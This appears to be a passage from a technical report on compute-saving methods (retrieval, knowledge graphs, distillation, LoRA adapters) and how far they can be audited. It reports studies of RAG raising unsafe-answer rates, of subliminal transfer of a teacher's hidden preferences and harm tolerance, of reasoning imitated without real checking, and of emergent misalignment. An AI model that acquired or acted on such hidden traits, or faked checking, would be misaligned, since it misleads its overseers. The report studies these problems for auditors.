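Corrections also take very little compute. After an editor changes a passage, embedding it again takes 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 900, or 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs, which a chip that achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second can do in less than a twentieth of a second. The editor works on a sentence and can see exactly what has changed, whereas someone who edits an Engram table has to work out which rows the different wordings of a fact will use.

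Deleting a document from the retrieval library may not remove its content from the system, because the model may have learned the same text in training. Singh and colleagues compared retrieval from new documents with retrieval from a model's own training data. For models with 728 million parameters or more, retrieving training data gave 72 to 92% of the benefit of retrieving new documents. Retrieval therefore helps mostly by resupplying information that was already in the training data. A hospital that deletes a dangerous guideline can guarantee that the system will no longer retrieve it, but the model may still reproduce the advice.

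### Safe documents and unsafe answers

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a Bloomberg study, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found that giving models access to a library of vetted documents made most of them less safe. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia, and used an automatic judge to classify the answers. With the paragraphs, the share of unsafe answers from Meta's Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

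Harmful material in Wikipedia explains only a little of this. Two judges agreed that a retrieved set contained a harmful document in just 5.3% of cases. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
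| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

For Llama-3-8B, safe documents account for 7.5 of the 9.2 percentage points (0.947 × 7.9). Gemma's low rates are misleading because it also refused 22% of harmless questions when the prompt included documents.

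An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe documents. In some, the model had used harmless information in a harmful way, such as by turning an article about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it had added dangerous knowledge of its own, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, does not carry over to summarising sources.

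These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers did not control what the search returned. Indira Saravanan and Fraser controlled the documents when they put 346 harmful questions to five newer open models. They tested four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. Every model gave the most harmful answers when the documents included the answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered 15.9% of the harmful questions correctly without documents and 82.9% with an article that included the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 6.4% and 41.3%.

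With documents on the same topic, the rate of harmful answers from Gemma, Llama and Ministral fell back to about its original level or below, while Qwen's stayed clearly above its original level. Random documents made every model safer than it was with no documents, so prompt length alone cannot be the cause. The Bloomberg finding about safe documents thus seems to hold for only some models.

A developer short of compute can easily overlook the extra testing this requires. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe when the documents included the answer. A team that adds a library to a small model with good safety results has to test the combination again, and perhaps again after every large change to the library.

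### Following a path through a graph

In a knowledge graph, each fact is a labelled link between two named things. Four facts from a pharmacist's reference books might look like this:

- clarithromycin → *blocks* → CYP3A4
- CYP3A4 → *breaks down* → simvastatin
- CYP3A4 → *breaks down* → midazolam
- simvastatin → *lowers* → cholesterol

Clarithromycin is an antibiotic, CYP3A4 is a liver enzyme, simvastatin treats high cholesterol, and midazolam treats anxiety before surgery. If the pharmacist asks which drugs could build up in a patient who takes clarithromycin, a program starts at clarithromycin and follows the link *blocks* to CYP3A4. It then follows *breaks down* to simvastatin and midazolam and returns those two names, even if no single book states that conclusion.

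The path is also the explanation: clarithromycin blocks the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin. Unlike an ordinary citation, this explanation is certain to be faithful, because the program only followed those links. If an editor deletes the first link, the answer disappears.

The explanation can still be wrong or incomplete. The graph leaves out the dose and the strength of the effect, and a missing link produces no warning. Longer paths are also more likely to contain an error. If 95% of the links are correct and mistakes are independent, a path of two links is right about 90% of the time and a path of five links about 77%.

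Many systems give the path to a language model as text and let it write the answer. This removes the guarantee, because the model can ignore the path and answer from memory. The citation experiments used passages, not graph paths, but nothing about a path prevents the same behaviour. Khan and Bhuyan describe earlier work, VERITAS, which found that two search agents' written reasoning did not always agree with the information they had retrieved or with their final answers.

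The graph makes it easy to test whether a model relies on a path. A researcher could replace simvastatin in the second link with pravastatin, a similar drug that depends much less on this enzyme. A model that follows the path will then name pravastatin, while one that relies on its training will still name simvastatin. A developer who needs to guarantee that the answer follows the path can have a program follow the links, and use the language model only to translate the question into a search and put the result into a sentence. The pharmacist would then need to check only that the search matched the question.

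### What a graph costs to build

People used to build knowledge graphs largely by hand, which was slow. GraphRAG, which *From Local to Global* (2024) introduced, gives the work to a language model. It is meant for questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are, which no five passages can answer. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) sets out how it builds an index:

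1. A language model reads every passage and extracts the entities, relations and claims.
2. Software joins them into one graph.
3. An algorithm divides the graph into communities of closely linked entities.
4. A language model writes a summary of each community, working from the smallest groups up to the largest.

To answer a question, the system shuffles the summaries into batches, has a model judge how helpful each batch is, and gives the best ones to a model that writes the answer. GraphRAG's answers were more comprehensive and more varied than those of ordinary RAG. The reader also has more steps to check, because a model wrote the answer from a summary, that summary from smaller summaries, and those from links a model had extracted.

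Step 1 needs at least one model call per passage, and step 4 needs one per community. Suppose the same library of 20 billion tokens is divided into 22 million passages, and for each passage an 8-billion-parameter model reads 900 tokens of text and 1,000 of instructions, then writes 500. Extraction alone takes about 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, almost three times the compute needed to embed the library and more than half of what Singh and colleagues used to pretrain their largest model. The model also has to write 11 billion tokens, which is slow on chips with limited bandwidth.

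Indexing a small library takes little compute. A hospital with half a million tokens of guidelines would need about 560 extraction calls, which one chip could run in roughly a minute. The main expense would be the pharmacists' time to check the links. An index can also save compute overall if people ask many broad questions about the same documents, because the summaries of the largest communities give competitive answers with a fraction of the tokens that other methods for such questions need.

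A developer can reduce the compute needed for a graph of a very large library in several ways. An extraction model with 1 billion parameters would take an eighth of the compute, but would probably make more mistakes. The system could also wait to write summaries until someone asks a question that needs them. The developer would save the most compute by replacing the extraction model with ordinary software that links any two names that appear in the same passage. But the graph would then record only that clarithromycin *appears with* simvastatin, which is enough to find the right passages but doesn't explain why the combination is dangerous. For large libraries, compute scarcity therefore discourages developers from building the kind of graph that is easiest to interpret.

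### Training small models on a graph

In March 2026 a group at Princeton proposed another use for graphs. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) argues that the industry should stop relying on ever larger general models and train small specialists instead. Experts would set down the concepts of a field in a knowledge graph or another formal system. Software would turn this into a curriculum of exercises for training a small model. Other models would divide up users' questions and send the parts to the right specialists.

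Unlike most work on retrieval, the proposal by Belova and colleagues is explicitly motivated by scarcity. They cite the cost of training, overloaded power grids and the energy that reasoning models use on every question, and they want specialist models that can run on a phone. Because this is a proposal by university researchers, it doesn't show what laboratories short of chips do.

In a curriculum built from the graph above, the path from clarithromycin to simvastatin becomes a question about a patient who takes both drugs, with a worked answer that names the enzyme. A graph with 1,000 entities and ten outgoing links from each contains 10,000 facts but about 100,000 two-step paths, each of which can become an exercise.

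Belova and colleagues expect the result to be easier to validate and more interpretable than one large model. Easier validation is a reasonable expectation, because an auditor could read the entire curriculum, which nobody can do with trillions of tokens of web text, and trace each exercise to its links in the graph. The graph also supplies a nearly complete set of test questions. At 500 tokens per question, a 3-billion-parameter model could answer all 100,000 two-step questions in about 13 minutes on one chip.

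The graph's links don't make the model interpretable in the strict sense, because training turns them into weights. The specialist may have learned that clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4 and that CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin. Or it may have memorised that the two drugs don't mix and learned to cite the enzyme as the reason afterwards. Either model would pass the exam with the same written explanation. To tell them apart, a researcher could hold back some two-step questions during training and test whether the model can still combine the facts, or look for the intermediate step in its internal activity. This is the same work as for any other transformer, except that the graph provides a clear list of what to look for.

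Control suffers most when developers train a model on a graph instead of having a program search it. When an editor deletes a link from a searched graph, the system stops using it at once. A model that has already trained on the link is unaffected by the deletion, so the developer has to retrain it or try to edit its weights. The developer can avoid some of this by keeping the graph in use after training. The small model writes its reasoning as a series of links, and a program looks up each one and rejects any that the graph does not contain. A lookup takes almost no compute compared with running the model, and a deleted link would fail the check even though the model's weights still encode it.

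## Distillation from larger models

Distillation trains a student model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a teacher model. It suits a developer short of compute because another company may already have paid to train the teacher. But the student can pick up traits from the teacher that nobody would notice by reading the training data.

### Four ways to learn from a teacher

At every position in a text, a language model gives each possible next token a probability. Ordinary training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. In the classic form of distillation, the student instead tries to match all of the teacher's probabilities, by minimising

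loss = −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student),

summed over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that after "take two", the teacher gives "tablets" a probability of 0.6, "pills" 0.3 and "aspirins" 0.1. A student with the same three probabilities has a loss of 0.90, the lowest possible. A student that swaps the values for "pills" and "aspirins" has a loss of 1.12. If the text continues with "tablets", ordinary training would score the two students equally, since both give that word 0.6. Distillation therefore teaches the student more at each position.

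Some developers also flatten both sets of probabilities with a setting called temperature, which gives unlikely tokens more weight. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got their best students without flattening.

Companies that keep their models closed rarely reveal full probabilities, but anyone with an account can collect the models' answers. The teacher responds to a large set of prompts, and the student trains on the responses as if people had written them. If the teacher also shows its chain of thought, the student can learn to write one too.

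In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher grades it token by token. In a simple version, each token's score is

log p(teacher) − log p(student).

If the student gave a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.1, the score is −1.6, and training makes the word less likely. Training therefore corrects mistakes the student actually makes. DeepSeek used this method, along with reinforcement learning, in the later stages of training V4.1-Flash.

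### Who pays for the teacher

By the earlier rules of thumb, the full compute for matching a teacher's probabilities is roughly

6 × student size × student tokens + 2 × teacher size × student tokens + 6 × teacher size × teacher tokens.

The three terms are the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher over the student's training text, and to train the teacher. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters learns from the 8-billion-parameter model described earlier, using 1 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, running the teacher takes 1.6 × 10²², and training the teacher took 4.8 × 10²³.

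Even without counting the compute used to train the teacher, the total is therefore 2.2 × 10²² FLOPs, enough to train the student on 3.7 trillion tokens without distillation. Distillation saves compute only if training on 1 trillion tokens with the teacher's probabilities produces a better student than training on 3.7 trillion without them.

Busbridge and colleagues tested when distillation is more efficient than ordinary training, using students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation was more efficient when a suitable teacher already existed or would have other uses, as long as the student's training data or compute stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Beyond that threshold, ordinary training caught up. If the developer had to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always produced a better model for the same total compute.

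A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues saw this when the teacher became too hard for the student to imitate. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found that when teachers graded the attempts of a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the most capable teacher was the least effective. A developer with few chips may therefore lose little by not using the best teacher available.

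Distillation saves the most for a company that uses someone else's teacher model. But rich companies also distill from their own larger models, as Google did for Gemma and Gemini and Apple did for its models. A company's use of distillation is therefore weak evidence that it is short of compute.

### The DeepSeek-R1 models

In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller models trained on its solutions, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), R1 generated long solutions to a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept those with correct answers and trained existing Qwen and Llama models on them. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model did better at maths than a model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning, probably because small models have difficulty finding good strategies on their own.

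Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, tested the version based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | GPQA (graduate science) | AIME 2024 (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after distillation from R1 | 49.0 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 | 22.5 |

They estimate that this distillation took 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 0.1% of the compute Meta used to train the original Llama model. Two of their assumptions are doubtful, but the errors largely cancel. They count all of R1's 671 billion parameters, although R1 is a mixture of experts that uses only about 37 billion per token. They also assume 750 tokens for each of the 800,000 training samples, while R1's solutions can be thousands of tokens long. With 37 billion active parameters and 5,000 tokens per sample, the total would be about 4.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Generating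 the solutions that DeepSeek rejected would add to this.

Wani and colleagues also say that creating a distilled 8-billion-parameter model is over 2,000 times more efficient than training an ordinary one. That comparison is misleading because the distilled model starts from an ordinary one, and it leaves out the compute used to train that model and R1. Distillation gave a university or start-up a capable reasoning model in a few hundred hours on one H100, provided that both of those expensive models were already available.

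### Leaving out the reasoning

A developer short of compute also has a reason to copy only a teacher's answers, leaving out its reasoning. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one large Qwen3 model respond to the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. They trained students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on each set of responses. The responses with reasoning were 5 to 20 times as long, so training on them took much more compute.

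Students trained to reason usually outperformed students of the same size trained only on answers. On open-ended maths, a 3-billion-parameter student trained to reason scored 55.4, while a 14-billion-parameter student trained only on answers scored 53.6. But for the same compute, training a larger student on answers alone usually worked better. Reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks, and mainly in students with at least 7 billion parameters.

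This is one of the more direct ways scarcity could make a model harder to monitor, because a student that learns only answers isn't trained to write down its intermediate steps. Boizard and colleagues found that training on 25 to 50% reasoning data captured most of the benefit. When they shuffled the two kinds of data together in those proportions, the students improved at maths but still wrote short responses, so an observer would have little to read.

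Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, mostly argue against training a student model on its teacher's answers alone. They accept it when a task is simple, when responses must be fast or memory is limited, when the teacher's reasoning is hidden or unreliable, or when the student works with outside tools. For routine business tasks, they want small models to extract information from text and leave facts and calculations to databases and ordinary programs.

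Their main objection is that an answer reveals only part of how the teacher reached it. Suppose a teacher model answers "no" when asked whether two drugs should be combined. The reason might be that one drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down the other, or that both damage the kidneys. If the two explanations are equally likely, the answer leaves out one bit of information. The student could learn either explanation, or a shortcut such as rejecting every combination that includes a particular drug. An auditor would see only "no" in both the training data and the student's replies.

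Fine-tuning a model on answers alone can also damage the reasoning it already writes. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), models trained this way produced valid written reasoning for only 59 to 84% of chemistry questions. Some still did so for nearly every question in maths or programming, so a developer would need to check each kind of task separately.

### Whether copied reasoning is the student's own

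A student model that writes out its reasoning gives an auditor more to read, but it may imitate the form of the teacher's reasoning without doing the same work. DeepSeek checked only final answers when it selected R1's solutions, a method that lets through solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that distillation improved a model's answers to medical questions but made its written reasoning less reliable. Even when both solutions being compared reached the correct answer, the distilled model's solution contained substantially more noise. Developers often train the next model on such solutions, which could pass on the errors.

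Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, looked for copied reasoning inside students of 0.5 to about 1 billion parameters. They made a series of teachers by blending the weights of a reasoning model with those of a model that gives short answers:

teacher = (1 − λ) × reasoning model + λ × short-answer model.

As λ rose from 0 to 1, each series of teachers abruptly stopped writing long reasoning. The researchers trained students on solutions from the different teachers and compared the resulting weight changes, each of which had up to 16 main directions in each part of the network. The students shared 5 to 8 of these directions while the teachers still reasoned at length, but most of the overlap disappeared once the teachers stopped.

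Removing the shared directions cut words such as "wait" and "recheck" to between 0.2% and 10% of their former rate and left short, complete solutions. In most of the pairings, removing random directions of similar strength worked nearly as well, so these results don't show precisely where the student stores its reasoning.

The students were less accurate than before distillation in 41 of 54 comparisons. They had learned to write as if they were checking their work without getting better at maths. This is troubling for anyone who monitors written reasoning, because "wait, let me check" is poor evidence that a small model has checked anything. Larger students may differ, since the R1 models improved a great deal.

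Kim and colleagues review other studies of model internals, with mixed results. One found that only 2.4% of the features that distillation changed were necessary and sufficient for the student's hesitation words. Some found that distillation had created new mechanisms, and others that it had reused old ones. Many SAE features that seemed to represent reasoning also switched on when researchers inserted a few words typical of reasoning into unrelated text. An SAE label such as "reasoning" therefore needs a causal test, and so does the student's written reasoning. As with the altered dose on page 12, a researcher could change an intermediate number in a student's solution and see whether the final answer changes to match.

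### Traits that the training data doesn't show

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student can acquire a teacher's preference from data that never mentions it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. They told a teacher that it loved a particular animal, such as the wolf, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
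2. They discarded every response that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining responses, without the instruction about wolves.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal, using 50 different questions with 100 replies to each.

Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its replies before this training and, in the best of several configurations, in 50.4% after it. The figure reached 97.9% when the system prompt in both training and testing identified the student as ChatGPT.

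The original explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. For example, a model might have two weights whose sum determines the numbers it writes. The second weight also makes it favour wolves. The teacher's second weight is 0.2 higher than the student's, so its numbers differ slightly. Training the student to match those numbers raises both of its weights by 0.1, because both affect the numbers equally. The student now writes the same numbers as the teacher and has picked up half of the teacher's extra preference for wolves.

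In a real network, let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights, and *J* a table of how much each weight affects each output. For a small difference, a training step changes the student's weights in proportion to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this change and Δ is

Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²,

which can't be negative. A small step towards the teacher's outputs therefore never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's. If the two models start from different weights, they have different tables, and this guarantee disappears.

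Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a more specific mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love an animal affects the teacher much as activation steering would, and the student learns to add a similar vector (a list of numbers) to its internal activity. When the researchers undid the student's change along that vector's direction, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. An auditor can therefore look for this change inside the model, even though the training data looks harmless.

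### How far the effect extends

Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as fragile. In their experiments, it depended on the size of the adapter (the small set of extra weights they trained) and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the prompt. A student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time when tested without that prompt. A preference for dolphins never transferred, and neither did any preference they tested in Llama 3.1.

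Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) contradict some of these limits in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They transferred a preference while training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. They also found transfer between models with different starting weights, though it was usually much weaker. The table shows how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than any of the control students did, and the typical size of the effect in those cases.

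| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting model helps a great deal but is not necessary. With on-policy distillation, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In this method, the student writes all the new text, so an auditor who inspected only that text would miss the teacher's influence.

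The signal may also be something simpler than a hidden code, such as how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that occurred at similar frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92% of the original effect, but OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36%. However, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. Statistical checks on training data might therefore catch some cases and miss others.

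All of this evidence involves very small models or harmless preferences, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the students' use of language. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) raises another doubt. In earlier studies the teacher's preference was always positive, so the student of an owl-loving teacher might have learned to mention owls more often without learning to like them.

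*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tests a setup closer to ordinary distillation and a trait that matters more. Tang and Yen trained one version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal, and another to avoid them. Both versions then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. They kept only the questions that every version could answer correctly, and used the correct answers to train an older Qwen model and students from other model families.

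Later, the students had to choose between meeting a business objective and avoiding harm to people. The older Qwen model avoided harm in 58.7% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the other. For IBM's Granite, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. A second family of teachers, based on Mistral, had weaker and less consistent effects, and there was no clear pattern in how often students refused harmful requests.

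About 2% of the tokens accounted for much of the difference. At these tokens, the teacher that wrote the answer used a different word from the one the other teacher would have chosen, often an ordinary word such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of training reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for the Qwen student and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Finding these tokens requires access to both teachers, and an outside auditor will seldom have access to even one. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect and could add the rewriter's own tendencies.

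Safety training after distillation taught the students to prefer safer choices and made them more cautious, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than the student of an unmodified teacher. A developer who distils a model therefore needs to test the teacher's behaviour as well as the quality of its answers.

### Undisclosed teachers

Outsiders often don't know which model was used as the teacher. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The same month, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models.

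DeepSeek trained the small R1 models on 800,000 samples, so even the smallest of Anthropic's three figures is large enough to matter in the later stages of training. MiniMax's alleged total is 16 times as large as the R1 set. The counts don't show how many exchanges a company used for training or how much they improved its models.

In 2025, DeepSeek responded to an earlier accusation in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature*. It said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but that its base model had trained on web pages, which could contain AI-written text. This suggests a wider problem with provenance, since a model can learn from another model's output without its developer intending it.

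Anthropic said it had built systems to detect distillation in its traffic, tightened account checks and shared information with other companies. Such defences may only redirect the copying to other models, as when Moonshot reportedly switched to Google's and Meta's. They can also reduce what honest users see. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the full chain of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Hiding the reasoning makes copying harder for rivals, but it also leaves outside auditors less to examine.

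Open weights don't solve this problem, because a file of weights doesn't record which models produced the training data. A developer that broke another company's terms also has a strong reason not to disclose it. An auditor would need to know the teacher's name and version, what it contributed and how the developer filtered its outputs. Even that might not be enough. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers had acquired them.

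If the student's original model is public, as with the Qwen and Llama models behind the R1 series, an auditor can compare its weights and behaviour with the distilled version's. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites early tools that describe the hidden effects of such weight changes or recover a teacher's trait from the data it produced. Without the original model or the data, the auditor has to guess which traits to test for.

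## Adapters for cheap fine-tuning

Lelapa AI, a South African company that builds language tools, gives scarce hardware as the reason for its adapter-based design. Adapters are small sets of extra weights trained on top of an unchanged model. *Designing AI Where Data and Compute Is Limited* (Shikwambane, 2026) describes the typical user as a researcher with a strong idea, a small budget, an unstable internet connection and no access to powerful chips.

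Lelapa's account is based on experiments by Leong, Shandilya and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting to the Low-Resource Double-Bind*. One of the authors worked at Lelapa, and the project drew on volunteers from Masakhane, a community that works on African languages. The volunteers used free chips from Google Colab and were told to avoid any hardware that a graduate student in Africa with limited funds couldn't get.

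The volunteers trained adapters for 12 African languages on top of RoBERTa-base, an older and very small language model. The training text ranged from about 1,000 sentences for Kinyarwanda to 31,000 for Swahili. They then trained the model to find names of people, places and organisations, and compared it with RoBERTa-base fine-tuned without a language adapter. The average F1 score was 0.69 with the adapters and 0.72 without. The adapter version did worse in 11 of the 12 languages, with the largest drop in Igbo, from 0.79 to 0.69.

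Shikwambane calls these results comparable, which is fair for most of the languages. But Leong and colleagues did not measure how much compute or memory the adapters saved. The experiment shows that adapters work on free hardware, but not that the volunteers needed them. RoBERTa-base has only about 125 million parameters, and the volunteers could probably have fine-tuned all of them on a free chip.

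### How LoRA works

The adapters in that study were extra components inserted between the model's existing parts. The most popular method today, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, instead adds a correction to the model's existing weight matrices. A weight matrix *W* is a table of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA freezes *W* and uses

*W* + (α/*r*) × *BA*

in its place. *B* is a tall, thin matrix with *r* columns, *A* is a short, wide one with *r* rows, and α is a fixed scale. The number *r* is the adapter's rank. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, the developer trains

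4,096 × 8 + 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers,

while *W* contains 16.8 million. LoRA therefore trains 0.39% as many. *B* starts at zero, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

The product *BA* is as large as *W*, but its entries can't vary freely. In a rank-1 adapter, every row of *BA* is a multiple of *A*. For example, if *B* is the column (1, 2) and *A* is the row (3, 5), the rows of *BA* are (3, 5) and (6, 10). The adapter can therefore only multiply the input by *A* to get a single number and add that multiple of *B* to the output. A rank-8 adapter does this eight times in parallel.

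### What LoRA saves

Adapters mainly save memory. To fine-tune every weight, a developer has to store each weight, the latest adjustment to it and several running averages, which together commonly take about 16 bytes per weight. The 8-billion-parameter model from earlier sections would need 128 gigabytes, more than one 80-gigabyte chip can hold. A rank-8 adapter for all the matrices of such a model has about 22 million weights, by the counts in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Training the adapter takes 0.35 gigabytes, plus some working space and 16 gigabytes for the frozen model.

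Memory use falls much less than the number of trainable weights, because the frozen weights still take up memory on the chip. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that the technique cut GPT-3's trainable weights 10,000-fold but memory use only threefold.

The saving in compute is even smaller. Two of the six operations per weight in the rule of six calculate how to change that weight. LoRA skips nearly all of these, so it needs about four of the six operations, or 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, gives the same figure.

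Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets if the adapter covered the MLP layers and the learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA fell behind when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. A right-or-wrong score provides about one bit per attempt, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million weights to store them in.

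LoRA is also useful to companies with plenty of chips, because one server can hold a single copy of a model and many adapters. A hundred customised versions of the 8-billion-parameter model would take up about 20 gigabytes as rank-8 adapters and 1,600 as full copies. A developer's use of LoRA is therefore weak evidence of compute scarcity, except in cases like Lelapa's.

### A change in a separate file

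An adapter should be easier to audit than ordinary fine-tuning because the whole change to the model is in one small file. Suppose a hospital trains an adapter to make a model write like its pharmacists, and the model starts to favour one manufacturer's drugs. An auditor can remove the adapter and ask the same questions again. If the bias disappears, the adapter caused it; otherwise, it came from the original model.

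An auditor can run the same test on a fully fine-tuned model, but only with a copy of the exact model the developer started from. Some developers merge the adapter into the weights before releasing a model, but if the original model is public, the auditor can subtract its weights and recover *BA*, apart from rounding errors.

The file's small size may matter more. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) used it in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* to study what a model learns when it is taught to reason. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, once by changing all its weights and once by training a rank-1 adapter on every matrix in every layer.

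| Test | Original model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 |

The adapter achieved 73 to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning while training less than 0.03% as many weights. The 73% figure is the least certain because it comes from AIME, where the scores correspond to 7 correct answers out of 30 for the original model, 15 with the adapter and 18 with full fine-tuning.

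The model has 64 layers with seven adapted matrices each, and every rank-1 adapter computes one number per token, so 448 numbers record everything the adapters do at each token. Ward and colleagues had a language model describe the texts in which each number was large. One was large for the word "Wait", another for single-letter variables in equations, and a third for numbers that mark positions in a molecule. Only 22% had a single clear meaning, about the same as for the model's ordinary neurons.

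They then trained an SAE on the 448 numbers, and 62% of its roughly 2,000 features had a clear meaning. This SAE has about 3 million weights, while an SAE for one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model has 540 million. A university with very little compute could therefore study everything an adapter computes, but could hardly do the same for a whole model.

But these labels only describe when a number is large. Ward and colleagues tried to show that individual parts of the adapter controlled the model's reasoning, but their results were inconclusive. They had to amplify a part to more than 50 times its normal strength before it had a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to write "Wait" repeatedly. The results were clearer when they removed larger pieces. The adapted model still beat the original without the adapter's attention parts, but it did badly on all three tests without the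 adapter's MLP parts.

### Small files with broad effects

A small adapter can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject the adapter was trained on. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered it after training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model began to recommend violence as a way to make quick money and to call for the end of humanity.

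In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced the same effect with a single rank-1 adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such an adapter has only 8,192 numbers. They also reported a sharp transition between good and bad behaviour during training, which was visible in the adapter itself. If this were reliable, a developer could monitor the adapter's weights for signs of bad behaviour.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, and the broad misbehaviour appeared again. They looked for the transition by comparing the adapter's movement over the five steps before each point in training with its movement over the five steps after. They found a sharp turn at around step 200, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour. They then trained the model on good advice and then on bad advice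 again, and the adapter's direction kept swinging back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse.

Rao and colleagues also nearly drew a false conclusion about repairing such models. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to repair the model and protect it from further bad advice. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and once they made the lengths similar, bad advice could corrupt the repaired model again.

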